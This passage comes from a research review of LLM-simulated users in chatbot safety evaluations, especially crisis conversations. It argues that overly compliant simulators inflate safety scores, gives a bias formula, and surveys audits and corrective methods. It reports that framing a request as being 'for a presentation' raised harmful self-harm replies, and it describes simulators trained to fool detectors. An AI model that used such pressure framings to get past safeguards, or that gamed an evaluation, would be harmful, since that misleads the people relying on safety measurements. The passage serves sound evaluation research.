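The researchers also found that models answering as the assistant drifted away from the assistant end of the axis in therapy-like conversations, particularly after a user disclosed something painful, but stayed close to it in coding and writing conversations. If a model playing the user drifted in the same way, crisis conversations might weaken its assistant habits. This is as speculative as the opposite conjecture, because Lu and colleagues measured only models playing the assistant.

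### Training a model on the user's side

If assistant training causes the problem, training a model on users' messages should reduce it. Naous and colleagues trained what they call "user language models" on 384,336 English conversations from WildChat. The models learned to write the user's next message from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. They also learned when real users stopped. The larger model, UserLM-8B, started from the base version of Llama 3 8B.

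They repeated the training, starting from the post-trained version of the same model, which comes close to testing whether assistant training has a lasting effect.

| Measure | Started from base model | Started from post-trained model | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for "human-written" from an AI detector | 80% | 57% | 90% |
| Words copied from the summary of the user's aim | 2.7% | 8.9% | 1.7% |
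| Accuracy in predicting when the user stops (F1, maximum 100) | 63.5 | 57.0 | not measured |
| Stays in the user's role | 94% | 95% | not measured |
| Keeps its own question when the assistant suggests another topic | 95% | 98% | not measured |

Assistant training clearly affected style, even after further training on hundreds of thousands of real conversations. But it had no clear effect on the measure closest to accepting redirection, where the simulator that had started as an assistant was slightly more resistant.

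Post-training may still be to blame. The post-trained Llama 3 8B kept to its question only 78% of the time when Naous and colleagues simply told it to play the user, so the training on users' messages may have removed a tendency that post-training had introduced. Checking this would require giving the untouched base model the same test, and they report no such result. The table does show that any such tendency is easy to train away, which matters for repairing simulators.

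### The same model before and after

Kang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of base and post-trained models. They had both versions of seven models write the user's next message in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chatbot logs and travel planning. The base versions' messages were more varied and closer to the overall mix of human messages.

The travel-planning results show one form of over-cooperativeness, which is telling the assistant everything at once. Each simulated traveller had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. On average, post-trained simulators expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. In one conversation, the assistant opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The person and the base model said they were fine and thanked it, while the post-trained model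 asked for places with outdoor seating that were careful about Covid.

Part of this difference comes from how preferences were counted. Post-trained models repeated the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to spot than the base models' paraphrases. Kang and colleagues also gave base models only the dialogue to continue, but told post-trained models that they were simulating a user. That instruction could itself encourage a model to show off its persona, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of training.

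They also compared what users did in each message (informing, requesting and so on) and in what order. Most base models were closer to people on this measure too, but Qwen2.5 was an exception.

A smaller experiment is consistent with the main result. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) sorted conversations into 500 clusters by user behavior, then compared the shares of real and simulated users in each. On writing tasks, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B was closer to real users than the post-trained version. This was a preliminary check on one pair of models, and it doesn't show whether the post-trained users were more agreeable or just different.

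Base models aren't better on every measure. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports that the base version of Llama 3 8B predicted WildChat users' messages much worse than the post-trained version did, with a perplexity (a common measure of how poorly a model predicts real text) of 98 against 26. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) found the reverse on Reddit comments in every model family it compared. Perhaps base models were trained on a lot of Reddit text and fewer chatbot conversations. If so, an evaluator who swaps in a base model can't assume it will sound like a chatbot user.

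These comparisons are good evidence that post-training makes simulated users less varied and probably too forthcoming. None of them measures how many simulated users give way after an assistant offers help or refuses a request.

### Do better assistants make worse users?

Naous and colleagues concluded roughly that better assistants make worse simulators, as one might expect if assistant training is to blame. GPT-4o strayed from its role and its question more often than GPT-4o-mini. But the larger of two post-trained Llama models was better at keeping to its question. The 8B model did so 78% of the time, compared with 55% for the 1B model.

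Results from newer models don't support the idea either. Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators on coding tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were among the closest to real users, and much closer than the smaller versions from the same companies. But even the closest simulator differed from real users almost nine times as much as two groups of real users differed from each other.

Comparing large and small assistants is a poor test of the hypothesis because they differ in more than assistant training. Larger models also follow instructions better, including an instruction to be difficult.

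Small simulators can make a test harder without being less agreeable. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) ran the τ-bench customer-service tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer, 63.6% when people did, and only about 48% when two small Qwen3.5 models did. Small assistants probably muddle the customer's instructions, which makes the agent fail more often. The Qwen models seem to be the released chat versions, although *MIMESIS* labels them "pretrained", so their result is probably not evidence against post-training. Mehri and colleagues use the same name for the post-trained model and add "Base" for the pretrained one. The figure for people matches the one Zhou, Sun and colleagues obtained with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, some of the gap between people and the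 commercial simulators is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

UserLM-8B has a similar problem. When it replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, a GPT-4o assistant's score on coding and mathematics fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. But the assistant also had less information, because UserLM-8B passed on only about 76% of the task's details, compared with 85% for GPT-4o.

The most serious problem for the hypothesis is that four of the five simulators in Huang's comparison pushed back more than real users did, even though all five were post-trained. Post-training may also reward correcting mistakes, which could explain this result, and GPT-6 Luna's pushback did look like fact-checking. But if "assistant bias" explains both simulated users who agree too much and those who argue too much, it predicts very little. A more useful version would make a specific prediction in advance, for instance that simulated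 users dispute false statements too often but accept well-meant advice too readily. Such a simulator would look stubborn in Huang's test and docile in a crisis conversation.

### Other explanations

At least six other causes could produce the same transcripts. Each makes a prediction that an evaluator could check.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Assistant training | The base version of the same model gives way less often with the same persona and prompt |
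| The persona has no reason to refuse | Acceptance falls when the persona includes a reason, such as fear of a police visit |
| The prompt asks for a resolution | Acceptance falls when the evaluator deletes that request |
| Stopping rules and turn limits | Agreement clusters near the end and moves when the limit moves |
| No stakes and no history | Paid actors also give way too readily, and adding a real person's history helps |
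| The simulator knows more than the user would | Simulated users accept sound advice and reject bad advice more reliably than people do |
| The simulator copies the assistant's tone | A warm assistant gets a warm user, and a curt one gets a curt user |

**Personas.** A typical persona might describe a lonely man who can't sleep and has begun to think about suicide. The description doesn't explain why he wouldn't call a crisis line. Many of Koko's users had reasons not to call, such as fear of the police or distrust of professionals, and a simulator model has to invent such reasons if the persona leaves them out.

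However, a thin persona alone shouldn't make everyone agree. Kang and colleagues point out that a short description fits many different people. A model that sampled fairly among them would produce some who call and some who don't. If nearly all of them call, something else is narrowing the range to agreeable people, and post-training is a good candidate. The two causes may therefore work together. If so, adding a reason to the persona could fix the behaviour even though training was partly responsible.

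Some prompts, such as τ-bench's, tell the simulated user to continue until it has achieved its goal. In a booking task, this encourages persistence. In a crisis conversation, the goal is often vague, such as "talk about how you feel", and accepting a phone number may be the closest the simulated user can get to achieving it. Evaluators can test this by changing one line of the prompt, and should probably do so before attributing the behavior to the model.

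Simulators are bad at ending conversations. Naous and colleagues told GPT-4o to stop once the user had what they wanted, but it almost never stopped where real users had (an F1 score of 1.4 out of 100). When Jeong and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the student, every conversation ran to the limit of 15 user messages, often with the student repeating the same reply. They had a separate model find where each conversation had really finished, which cut the average length to between five and six messages.

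This is a better explanation of why simulated users stay in a conversation than of why they agree, but it can distort counts of both. An evaluator who sees ten extra turns of thanks might record a very grateful user, when the simulator had nothing left to say and no working way to end the conversation.

A simulated user loses nothing by promising to call, but this lack of stakes can't fully explain why simulators give way, at least when it comes to politeness. The people who played customers in τ-bench had nothing at stake either, and they were still far less polite than GPT-4o.

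A person's history may matter more than assistant training. Someone whose last call to a crisis line went badly has a reason to refuse that no general training would supply. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of users of role-playing chatbots, trained a separate simulator on each person's past sessions. In a small comparison covering two people, AI judges tried to tell real messages from simulated ones. They did little better than chance when the simulators were built from a post-trained model, so the researchers chose that model. Simulators built from its base version, with the same lightweight training, fooled one of the judges only 36% of the time, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. With enough personal history, starting from an assistant may not be much of a handicap, but two people are far too few to be sure.

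**Knowledge.** A model's training data includes the facts that crisis lines are usually confidential and that panic attacks pass. A frightened person may not know this, and might refuse help because of a mistaken belief that the simulator lacks. Kang and colleagues consider this a problem for base and post-trained models alike, since both are trained on far more text than any user has read. Huang's instruction to use only what the user had shown they knew doesn't cleanly test this, because Huang also told Luna to react to the assistant's stance.

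The assistant's kind tone may also make simulators give way, because language models continue text in the style of what came before, and about half of the preceding text in these tests is a chatbot being kind. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message strongly predicted how assistant-like the assistant's next reply would be. A simulated user may depend on the assistant's latest message in the same way. User-role activation weakens over a conversation, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a drift back to the assistant persona.

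Testing simulated users with a rude assistant would help to show whether they are warm by default or copy the assistant's tone. If they thank it as warmly as they thank a kind one, they aren't copying its tone. If they turn rude, their warmth in ordinary tests comes largely from the assistant being tested, and a comparison between two chatbots would partly measure how much each one's tone influences the simulated user.

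## How much does a compliant simulated user inflate measured safety?

A compliant simulated user can inflate measured safety by anything from nothing to tens of percentage points, depending largely on how much worse the assistant does when the user refuses. There is no inflation if the assistant handles a refusal as well as an acceptance. But an assistant that gives up at the first "no" can score far too well. Nobody has measured the inflation in a crisis test, because that requires knowing how often real users accept a referral. An evaluator can still calculate it for any assumed acceptance rate, and recent studies provide some of the other numbers needed.

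### Calculating the bias

Suppose the assistant under test makes a referral in every conversation, and a share a of users accept it. The assistant passes the test with probability p when the user accepts and s when the user refuses. Its score is the average of the two, weighted by how often users give each answer:

score = a × p + (1 − a) × s

This is the same as s + a × (p − s). Subtracting the score with real users from the score with simulated users therefore cancels the separate s and leaves the bias:

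bias = (a_sim − a_real) × (p − s)

Here a_sim and a_real are the acceptance rates of simulated and real users. The bias is large only if simulated users accept much more often than real users and the assistant does much worse when the user refuses. For example, an assistant might pass 95% of the time when the user accepts and 15% when the user refuses. If the simulator's acceptance rate is 50 percentage points too high, that assistant's score will be 40 points too high. If the assistant instead passed 90% of the time when the user refuses, its score would be only 2.5 points too high.

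The bias is zero if simulated users accept as often as real ones, or if the assistant does equally well whether or not the user accepts. It is also zero if evaluators grade only the assistant's first reply, because the user hasn't reacted yet.

The bias can be negative, making the assistant look less safe than it is, if simulated users are argumentative and refuse too often. It can also be negative if the assistant does worse after acceptance than after refusal. For example, it may wrap up as soon as the user agrees to call, without checking that they are safe for now. If the assistant passes 70% of the time after acceptance and 90% after refusal, simulated users who accept 50 percentage points more often than real users lower its score by 10 points.

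Compliance also shrinks the measured differences between assistants. If two assistants pass equally often after acceptance, the difference between their scores is (1 − a) times the difference between their values of s. The difference in scores is therefore 60% of the difference in s when 40% of users accept, and 10% when 90% accept.

The share of users who accept can change which assistant ranks higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistant A passes 98% of the time when users accept and 50% when they refuse, while assistant B passes 90% and 80%. A leads 93% to 89% if 90% of users accept, but B leads 84% to 69% if only 40% do.

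The formula assumes that simulated users differ from real ones only in how often they accept. But simulated users' refusals may also be easier to handle. If a simulated user says "maybe later" where a real one would say "stop giving me that number", the test overstates s. This adds (1 − a_sim) × (s_sim − s_real) to the bias, and an error in p adds a matching term.

A compliant user may also end the test early, which gives the assistant fewer chances to fail. In *SIM-UT*, the simulated patient could stop before the ten-message limit, and mostly did so when satisfied with the answer. If an assistant has a 3% chance of a serious mistake in each reply, it has a 91% chance of making none in three replies, but only a 74% chance of making none in ten.

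### What chatbots do after a refusal

The audit by Nepal and colleagues is the best source for s in suicide conversations. In September 2026 they ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in total. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians adapted from a standard suicide-risk scale. Five statements expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five an intention to act.

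The chatbot's first reply contained a referral to outside help in 99.7% of conversations, and the simulated user then declined up to ten times. Persistence is the number of refusals after which the chatbot still made a referral. Average persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Across all the chatbots, 27.4% of conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal. Companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

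In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 responded to the disclosure with crisis-line numbers for two countries. When the user said they would rather keep talking, it said it was there and "not going anywhere". It also checked whether the user was safe, but it no longer suggested outside help.

The script then changed the subject to medieval history for ten lines. The chatbot raised outside help again at some point in 53.6% of conversations. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 99.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.3%.

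Chatbots persisted only slightly longer when the disclosure was more serious, with an average of 3.01 refusals for a passive wish to be dead, 3.30 for active thoughts and 4.27 for an intention to act. Severity made more difference after the change of subject, when the share of conversations with a new referral rose from 40.0% for the mildest disclosures to 68.4% for the most serious. Which chatbot the user was talking to still mattered far more than severity.

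Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version always persisted less. The average fell by about half for both OpenAI models. It fell only slightly for the two Claude models, which were already close to zero, and for Gemini Flash, which stayed above nine.

This seems to conflict with Transluce's evaluation, which found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis. But Transluce tested models released up to July 2026, and all five newer versions came out in September. Both findings could also be true of a single model, because a developer could improve the first reply while making the chatbot quicker to drop the subject.

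Chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing. Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 asked most often, in 12.2% of its replies after a refusal, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never did.

The least persistent chatbots were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This result is less certain than the others because the behaviour is hard to judge. The model that coded the replies marked it in 35% of a shared sample, while Claude Opus 5 marked it in 14.5%. The script may also encourage the behaviour, since in the second refusal the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one they can talk to.

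Persistence is a strict measure. The script moved on to medieval history after the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that would have returned to the subject in its next reply scores the same as one that had given up. Errors by the model that looked for referrals had little effect. A second model found a referral in 11.4% of the replies that had ended the refusals, but counting these changed no average by more than 0.21.

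The simulated user also had no age, history or circumstances. The researchers accessed the chatbots through developer interfaces, without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add. All the conversations were in English.

No simulated user in the audit accepted the referral, so the audit provides s but not p. This is its most important gap for estimating inflation. The audit also can't show how much of the drop-off the refusals caused, because a chatbot might have stopped repeating a phone number even if the user had ignored it.

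### A worked example

The table applies the formula to four of these chatbots. When the user refuses, a chatbot passes only if it still recommends outside help after all ten refusals, so s is the share of these conversations in which it does. The example assumes that a chatbot always passes when the user accepts (p = 1), and that 90% of simulated users and 40% of real users accept. These acceptance rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one for crisis conversations with chatbots.

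| Chatbot | Kept the referral through ten refusals | Score if 90% accept | Score if 40% accept | Inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.6% | under 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 95.5% | 72.8% | 23 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 92.6% | 55.6% | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 50 |

All four chatbots score at least 90% with the compliant users, so a developer might conclude that they are about equally good. Each chatbot behaves the same way in both columns, but their scores differ by up to 60 points with the more reluctant users.

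Compliant simulated users could also hide a decline between versions. GPT-6 Sol replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, and on this measure it is 17 points worse with the reluctant users but only 3 points worse with the compliant ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 120 conversations per version with the reluctant users and more than 1,000 with the compliant ones.

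The example is sensitive to the assumed acceptance rates. Every 10 points by which the simulated user's acceptance rate exceeds that of real users add 7.4 points to GPT-6 Sol's score. About 22% of Koko users told the bot they were very likely to use a crisis service. If real users accepted at that rate, GPT-6 Sol's real score would be 42% rather than 55.6%.

The estimate is even more sensitive to the assumption that anyone who refuses does so ten times, which few real people would do. If GPT-6 Sol were equally likely to drop the referral after each refusal, keeping it through ten refusals 26% of the time would mean keeping it through any single refusal about 87% of the time. For users who refuse only once, the inflation would then be about 6 points instead of 37. The true figure could well be higher than 6, because chatbots often dropped the referral abruptly at the first refusal, but 37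 points is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

### Is dropping the referral unsafe?

The example counts every dropped referral as a failure, which is doubtful. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated the referral, but it asked about the user's safety and offered to keep talking in every reply after a refusal. It also raised outside help again in 76% of conversations once the user had changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated the referral, but it asked about safety in 2% of its replies after a refusal and offered to keep talking in under 1%.

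Claude's 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the coding instructions counted any question about the user's state or risk, including how they were feeling, so "what happened today?" would qualify. The figure also covers only about one reply per conversation, because Claude usually dropped the referral at once, which ended that part of the script.

The next table shows the inflation in percentage points under three definitions of a pass after refusal, again assuming that p is 1 and that simulated users accept 50 points too often. The column for safety questions is rougher than the others because its figures are shares of replies rather than conversations.

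| Chatbot | Keeps the referral through ten refusals | Asks about safety after a refusal | Makes a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | under 1 | 49 | under 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 37 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 0 | 12 |

The same compliant users make Claude look far safer than it is by one definition, and Gemini by another. Evaluators therefore have to calculate inflation separately for each criterion in the rubric, because no single figure holds for a simulator, or even for a simulator paired with a particular chatbot.

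It isn't obvious which definition is best. Repeating a phone number ten times could drive a frightened person out of the conversation, but no longer offering it after one "no" could leave them without help they might have accepted an hour later. To respond well, a chatbot probably needs to ask about safety, show interest in why the user doesn't want to call, and offer help again later. No chatbot in the audit combined persistence, attention to safety, openness about its limits and curiosity about the user's reasons.

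### Has anyone varied only the user's compliance?

Mock and colleagues came closest to answering this question, with the copied conversations in SAFE-Teen. Because the copies have identical histories, differences in their failure rates directly measure p − s. When the teenager pushed back on a limit instead of accepting it, failures on the criteria for mental-health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots when they had no added instructions about teenage users.

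If simulated teenagers accepted limits 50 points more often than real ones, which is again only an assumption, the formula would give an inflation of 5 to 6 points on these criteria, far less than the 37 points in the GPT-6 Sol example. The inflation is smaller because many chatbots in SAFE-Teen failed even when the teenager cooperated, which left less room for their scores to fall, and because the test didn't require them to withstand ten refusals.

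Mock and colleagues single out these criteria because pushback affected them, so the estimate of 5 to 6 points may not apply to the rest of the rubric. The teenager who pushed back also used emotional pressure, so the copies differed in more than whether the teenager agreed. The comparison includes only conversations in which the chatbot had set a limit, not those in which it simply did what the teenager asked.

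When the teenager declined outside help, more than 90% of the chatbots failed more often on emotional dependence, which covers encouraging the user to rely on the chatbot. A test in which teenagers always accept help would therefore understate this problem for nearly every chatbot.

Like pushback, what the chatbot was told beforehand made a large difference. When Mock and colleagues told the chatbot the user's age and instructed it to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Testing a chatbot without the instructions it will have in a real product could therefore cause a bigger error than using simulated users who are too agreeable.

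A second estimate comes from ImpactBench, where removing the instructions to apply pressure lowered the failure rate by 3.9 points, though that could be chance. Neither SAFE-Teen nor ImpactBench compares its simulated users with real ones, so they estimate p − s but not the excess acceptance. For customer-service tasks, researchers have tested the same assistant with people and with simulators, and it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators. No published study appears to have made this comparison for crisis conversations.

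### Chatbots also fail with users who don't resist

Having a compliant user doesn't guarantee high safety scores, according to *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). The team at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages in advance, so the user couldn't react to what the model said. Most of the longer conversations had three user messages.

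Each conversation had its own list of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. The best model earned 88.4% of the available weight and the median model 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had edited with the list in front of them earned 98.7%. The median model scored very high on avoiding harmful content (94.5%) and moralizing (98.2%), but much lower on calming the situation (46.0%) and providing suitable resources (70.3%).

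The best-known result concerns conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. In 35.3% of them, the model's final reply left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. This looks inconsistent with Nepal and colleagues' finding that chatbots nearly always make a referral.

The results conflict much less than they seem to. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete conversations and found that 5.5% never suggested any form of human help. Incomplete conversations made up 35.3% of the crises the models recognized, so the models failed to mention any human help in about 2% of recognized crises. Nepal and colleagues counted any mention of an outside person or service as a referral, while the clinicians in DistressBench often wanted something more specific, and wanted it in the last reply.

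Missing referrals in DistressBench are therefore mostly incomplete referrals. They still affect the inflation estimate, because they suggest that p is well below 1 under a demanding rubric, and a lower p reduces the maximum inflation. If a chatbot provided everything the clinicians wanted in only 65% of conversations with users who accept, a simulator that is 50 percentage points too compliant could inflate the chatbot's score by at most about 32 points, even if the chatbot failed every time a user refused.

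DistressBench also shows that referrals can disappear without a refusal. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample of 200, the model suggested human help earlier but not in its final reply. Models scored about 6 points lower in longer conversations than in single exchanges. The researchers don't attribute this gap to models getting worse as a conversation goes on, because the longer cases may have been harder and clinicians barely agreed with one another when rating individual replies within a conversation.

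One finding does support the worry about compliant users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave an empty final reply in 7.5% of runs, apparently because a filter blocked its response. The rate was 34.2% when the user's distress was escalating and 15.3% in runs about uncontrolled anger, but only 0.8% in runs about planning suicide. A test with calm, grateful users could easily miss a fault that mainly affects agitated ones.

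The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. An empty reply early in a conversation also made later ones more likely, so 7.5% is probably too high. The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, had an empty final reply in 1.7% of runs.

DistressBench used fixed user messages, so it can't show whether simulated users are too compliant or how much that would affect measured safety. Rein and colleagues note that the design can't test how a model adapts to a user who escalates.

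### Real conversations that looked safer than the tests

Evidence from actual use also seems to contradict the claim that tests exaggerate safety. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared test results with 20,000 real conversations between users and Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, and found far fewer failures in the real conversations. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI, and the other two were at Northwestern University and New York University.

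Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to search the conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk, and it flagged 800. Ash's own risk detector, which displays a banner with crisis resources, had caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists reviewed the rest and found real risk in 80. Ash itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of those, and the three misses involved self-harm rather than suicide. The reported failure rate is 0.38%, or three in 800.

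That denominator includes more than 260 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. Without them the rate is about 0.56%, if every case the detector caught was genuine. Either figure is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the model hadn't flagged. The threshold for sending a conversation to the psychologists also rose from a flag in at least one of four passes in the first half of the sample to at least three of four in the second half.

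Ash did worse on published tests. On one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, its rate of harmful replies rose from 0.4% to 10% after the user added that the request was for a presentation. In another test, it answered suicide-related questions directly 11.3% of the time. The researchers count this as a failure rate, but some of the questions asked for national statistics or good sources of help, and answering those directly isn't a failure.

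The tests and the audit differ in too many ways to show whether compliant users inflate scores. The tests used fixed prompts rather than simulated users, and many of the prompts were deliberate attempts to obtain harmful information, which few of Ash's users would make. The tests also left out the risk detector and its banner. One would expect a low failure rate among ordinary users of the complete product whether or not simulated users are too cooperative.

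The prompt about a presentation gives some evidence of how assistants respond when a user doesn't accept the first answer. It raised Ash's rate of harmful replies on self-harm and suicide by nearly 10 points, and GPT-5.1's from 44% to 54%. But GPT-5's rate barely changed, and GPT-5.2's fell from 29% to 23%. Since mild pressure affected the assistants differently, a compliant simulated user wouldn't inflate all their safety scores equally.

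Stamatis and colleagues checked whether crisis resources appeared in the real conversations, but not whether users accepted them or what Ash did if they declined. The audit is therefore comparable to the first replies in the study by Nepal and colleagues, where every chatbot also did well. A chatbot could pass the audit in every conversation and still stop mentioning outside help as soon as a user declined it.

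## Can over-cooperation be detected and corrected without creating users who resist too much?

Evaluators can partly detect and correct over-cooperation without creating users who resist too much. They can detect it with a few simple counts if they have real users to compare with, and training a simulator on real conversations usually works better than telling it to be difficult. But researchers have tested most corrections on shopping, writing or customer service. Evaluators still can't determine how often a realistic user should accept a crisis referral, even from the corrections tested on emotional conversations.

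### Acceptance per referral

Suppose a simulated user turns down three referrals and accepts the fourth. The acceptance rate is 100% if the evaluator counts conversations and 25% if they count referrals. Counting referrals is more informative, but the result depends partly on the assistant, because one that keeps repeating a phone number gets more refusals from the same reluctant user. The fairest way to compare simulated and real users is therefore by how often they accept the first referral.

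Polite refusals such as "thanks, maybe later" need their own category, as do users who ignore the suggestion or leave.

Errors by the judge can also hide over-cooperation. In *ConvApparel*, the study of simulated shoppers, a model judge matched human raters about 81% of the time on whether a shopper had accepted a recommendation. Suppose a model judging whether users accept a referral is wrong 19% of the time, whether or not the user accepted. If 90% of simulated users and 40% of real users accept, the judge would report about 75% and 44%, so the true gap of 50 points would appear to be only 31. An evaluator could estimate the judge's error rate by having people label a few hundred of the replies, and then correct for it.

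### Goal-survival curves

A goal-survival curve shows what share of simulated users still want what they first asked for after one refusal, two refusals and so on. The evaluator draws the curve by having these users talk to an assistant that always refuses. The figures below are invented.

| Refusals so far | Real users still pursuing the goal | Default simulator | Simulator told to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
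| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 35% | 98% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 97% |
| 3 | 38% | 8% | 96% |
| 5 | 25% | 3% | 95% |

A test with the default simulator would rarely show how an assistant handles a third request, because only 15% of the simulated users make one. With the persistent simulator, nearly all simulated users are still asking after five refusals, by which point three-quarters of real users have stopped.

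Among users who continue after the first refusal, 57% of default simulated users give up at the second (20 of every 35), compared with 29% of real users (20 of every 70). The default simulated users therefore give up too readily at both points, so making them ignore only the first refusal wouldn't fix the problem.

Users who are still asking at the turn limit shouldn't count as having given up. The standard way to handle them, from medical survival studies, is to multiply the share who continue at each step:

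S(k) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

Here n is the number of users who received a given refusal, and d is the number who then dropped the goal. Suppose 30 of 100 users drop it after the first refusal, and 10 of the remaining 70 run out of messages before the second. If 15 of the other 60 drop it after the second refusal, S(2) is 0.70 × 0.75, or 52.5%. Dividing the 45 still asking by the original 100 would give 45%, which wrongly counts the 10 who ran out of messages as having given up.

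This method assumes that users whose conversations ended early would have behaved like the others. That is reasonable when a turn limit ends the conversation, but not when a user leaves in anger and looks for the same thing elsewhere, so evaluators should plot departures separately.

Drawing the curve separately for two kinds of refusal also tests whether simulated users respond to the difference. Perhaps 85% of real users keep asking after a flat "I can't help with that", and 55% do so after a reply that recognises why they asked. If 98% of the persistent simulated users keep asking in both cases, they can't be used to tell which refusal works better.

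### Trying the simulator on a bad assistant

ConvApparel applies the same idea to the whole conversation. The researchers collected 4,146 shopping conversations with 897 paid participants, who didn't know some of them were dealing with a deliberately bad assistant. It misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched a degraded version of the catalogue. People reported more than twice as much frustration with it as with the good assistant. They also accepted fewer of its recommendations, though the drop of about 11% could be due to chance.

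Three simulators then talked to both assistants. The first had only a prompt, which told it to quit if it felt "overly annoyed", and it remained unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The second saw three similar human conversations before writing each message, and the third was fine-tuned (trained further) on the human conversations. These last two simulators became more frustrated with the bad assistant and accepted less from it, much as people did, even when all their examples came from conversations with the good one.

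Real examples worked for ConvApparel, but they didn't make GPT-6 Luna more sensitive to being challenged when Huang tried them. This might be because ConvApparel supplied whole conversations and Huang supplied single replies.

An evaluator could adapt the test to crisis conversations by comparing an assistant that asks what has happened with one that pastes the same phone number into every reply. If simulated users accept help equally often from both, something is probably wrong with the simulation. Evaluators can check this without human data, but they need such data to judge whether a difference is the right size. Collecting it by deliberately giving people in crisis a bad chatbot would be unethical, though logs from older, worse chatbots might help.

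Evaluators should count what users do in these tests, because frustration is hard to read from a transcript. The judge's ratings of satisfaction and frustration correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with the shoppers' own reports, and human outsiders did no better. The judge also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants.

### Five corrections and what they require

| Correction | What changes | What it requires |
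|---|---|---|
| Instruction to persist | One or two lines of the prompt | Almost nothing, apart from checking the result |
| Profiles from real logs | The prompt gains habits copied from a real user | Logs with several messages per user |
| Fine-tuning on real users | The model itself | Thousands of real conversations and a training run |
| Adversarial training | The model, over several rounds, to fool a detector | The same data and repeated training |
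| Disclosure gating | The user reveals more only if the assistant earns it | Written rules, a list of secrets for each persona, and usually training |

Instructing simulated users to be less cooperative can correct the average level of resistance but make the wrong users reluctant, as happened with Chen's matchmaking customers. This is worth trying first because it takes little effort, but the evaluator has to check whether it has made everyone stubborn.

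*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) built 7,275 user profiles from the public WildChat logs. Each profile lists up to 15 of a person's habits as commands, such as asking for more options when unsatisfied, with examples from that person's messages. The researchers then simulated 600 real conversations with and without the profiles. GPT-4o compared each simulated conversation with the real one and judged whether the simulated user matched the real user on five dimensions. The match rate was 24.2% without the profiles and 45.3% with them.

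The starting figure is inflated by technical knowledge, one of the five dimensions, which the simulator already matched 93% of the time. On the other four (personality, writing style, information-sharing and pacing), adding a profile raised the average match rate from about 7% to 33%. None of the five directly measures whether the user accepts a suggestion, although personality includes patience.

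A profile can make a simulated user more compliant. One customer-service task required the customer to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling the booking. With a hesitant person's profile, the simulated customer agreed to cancel on the first attempt. The profile describes how someone writes, not what they would do about a refund, though real people who write hesitantly may well give in sooner. For a crisis test, a profile would need to include how the person has responded to earlier offers of help.

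In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a program generates personas for a task, and a language model repeatedly revises the program to make the simulated conversations look more human and cover a wider range of real behaviour. In customer service, people judged the resulting simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the default simulator and 80.0% for actual customers.

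A detector's verdict is a poor substitute for counting refusals, because looking human and reacting realistically don't always go together. On WildChat tasks, the revised simulator matched real users on the detector's score for human likeness, averaging 0.99 out of 1. Yet it scored 35 out of 100 for clarifying behaviour, which includes pushback, no better than the default simulator's 37 and far below the 86 for people. In ConvApparel, by contrast, a detector spotted nearly all the simulated shoppers, including those that reacted realistically to the bad assistant. Word choice alone identified simulated conversations 92% of the time.

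### Training on real users

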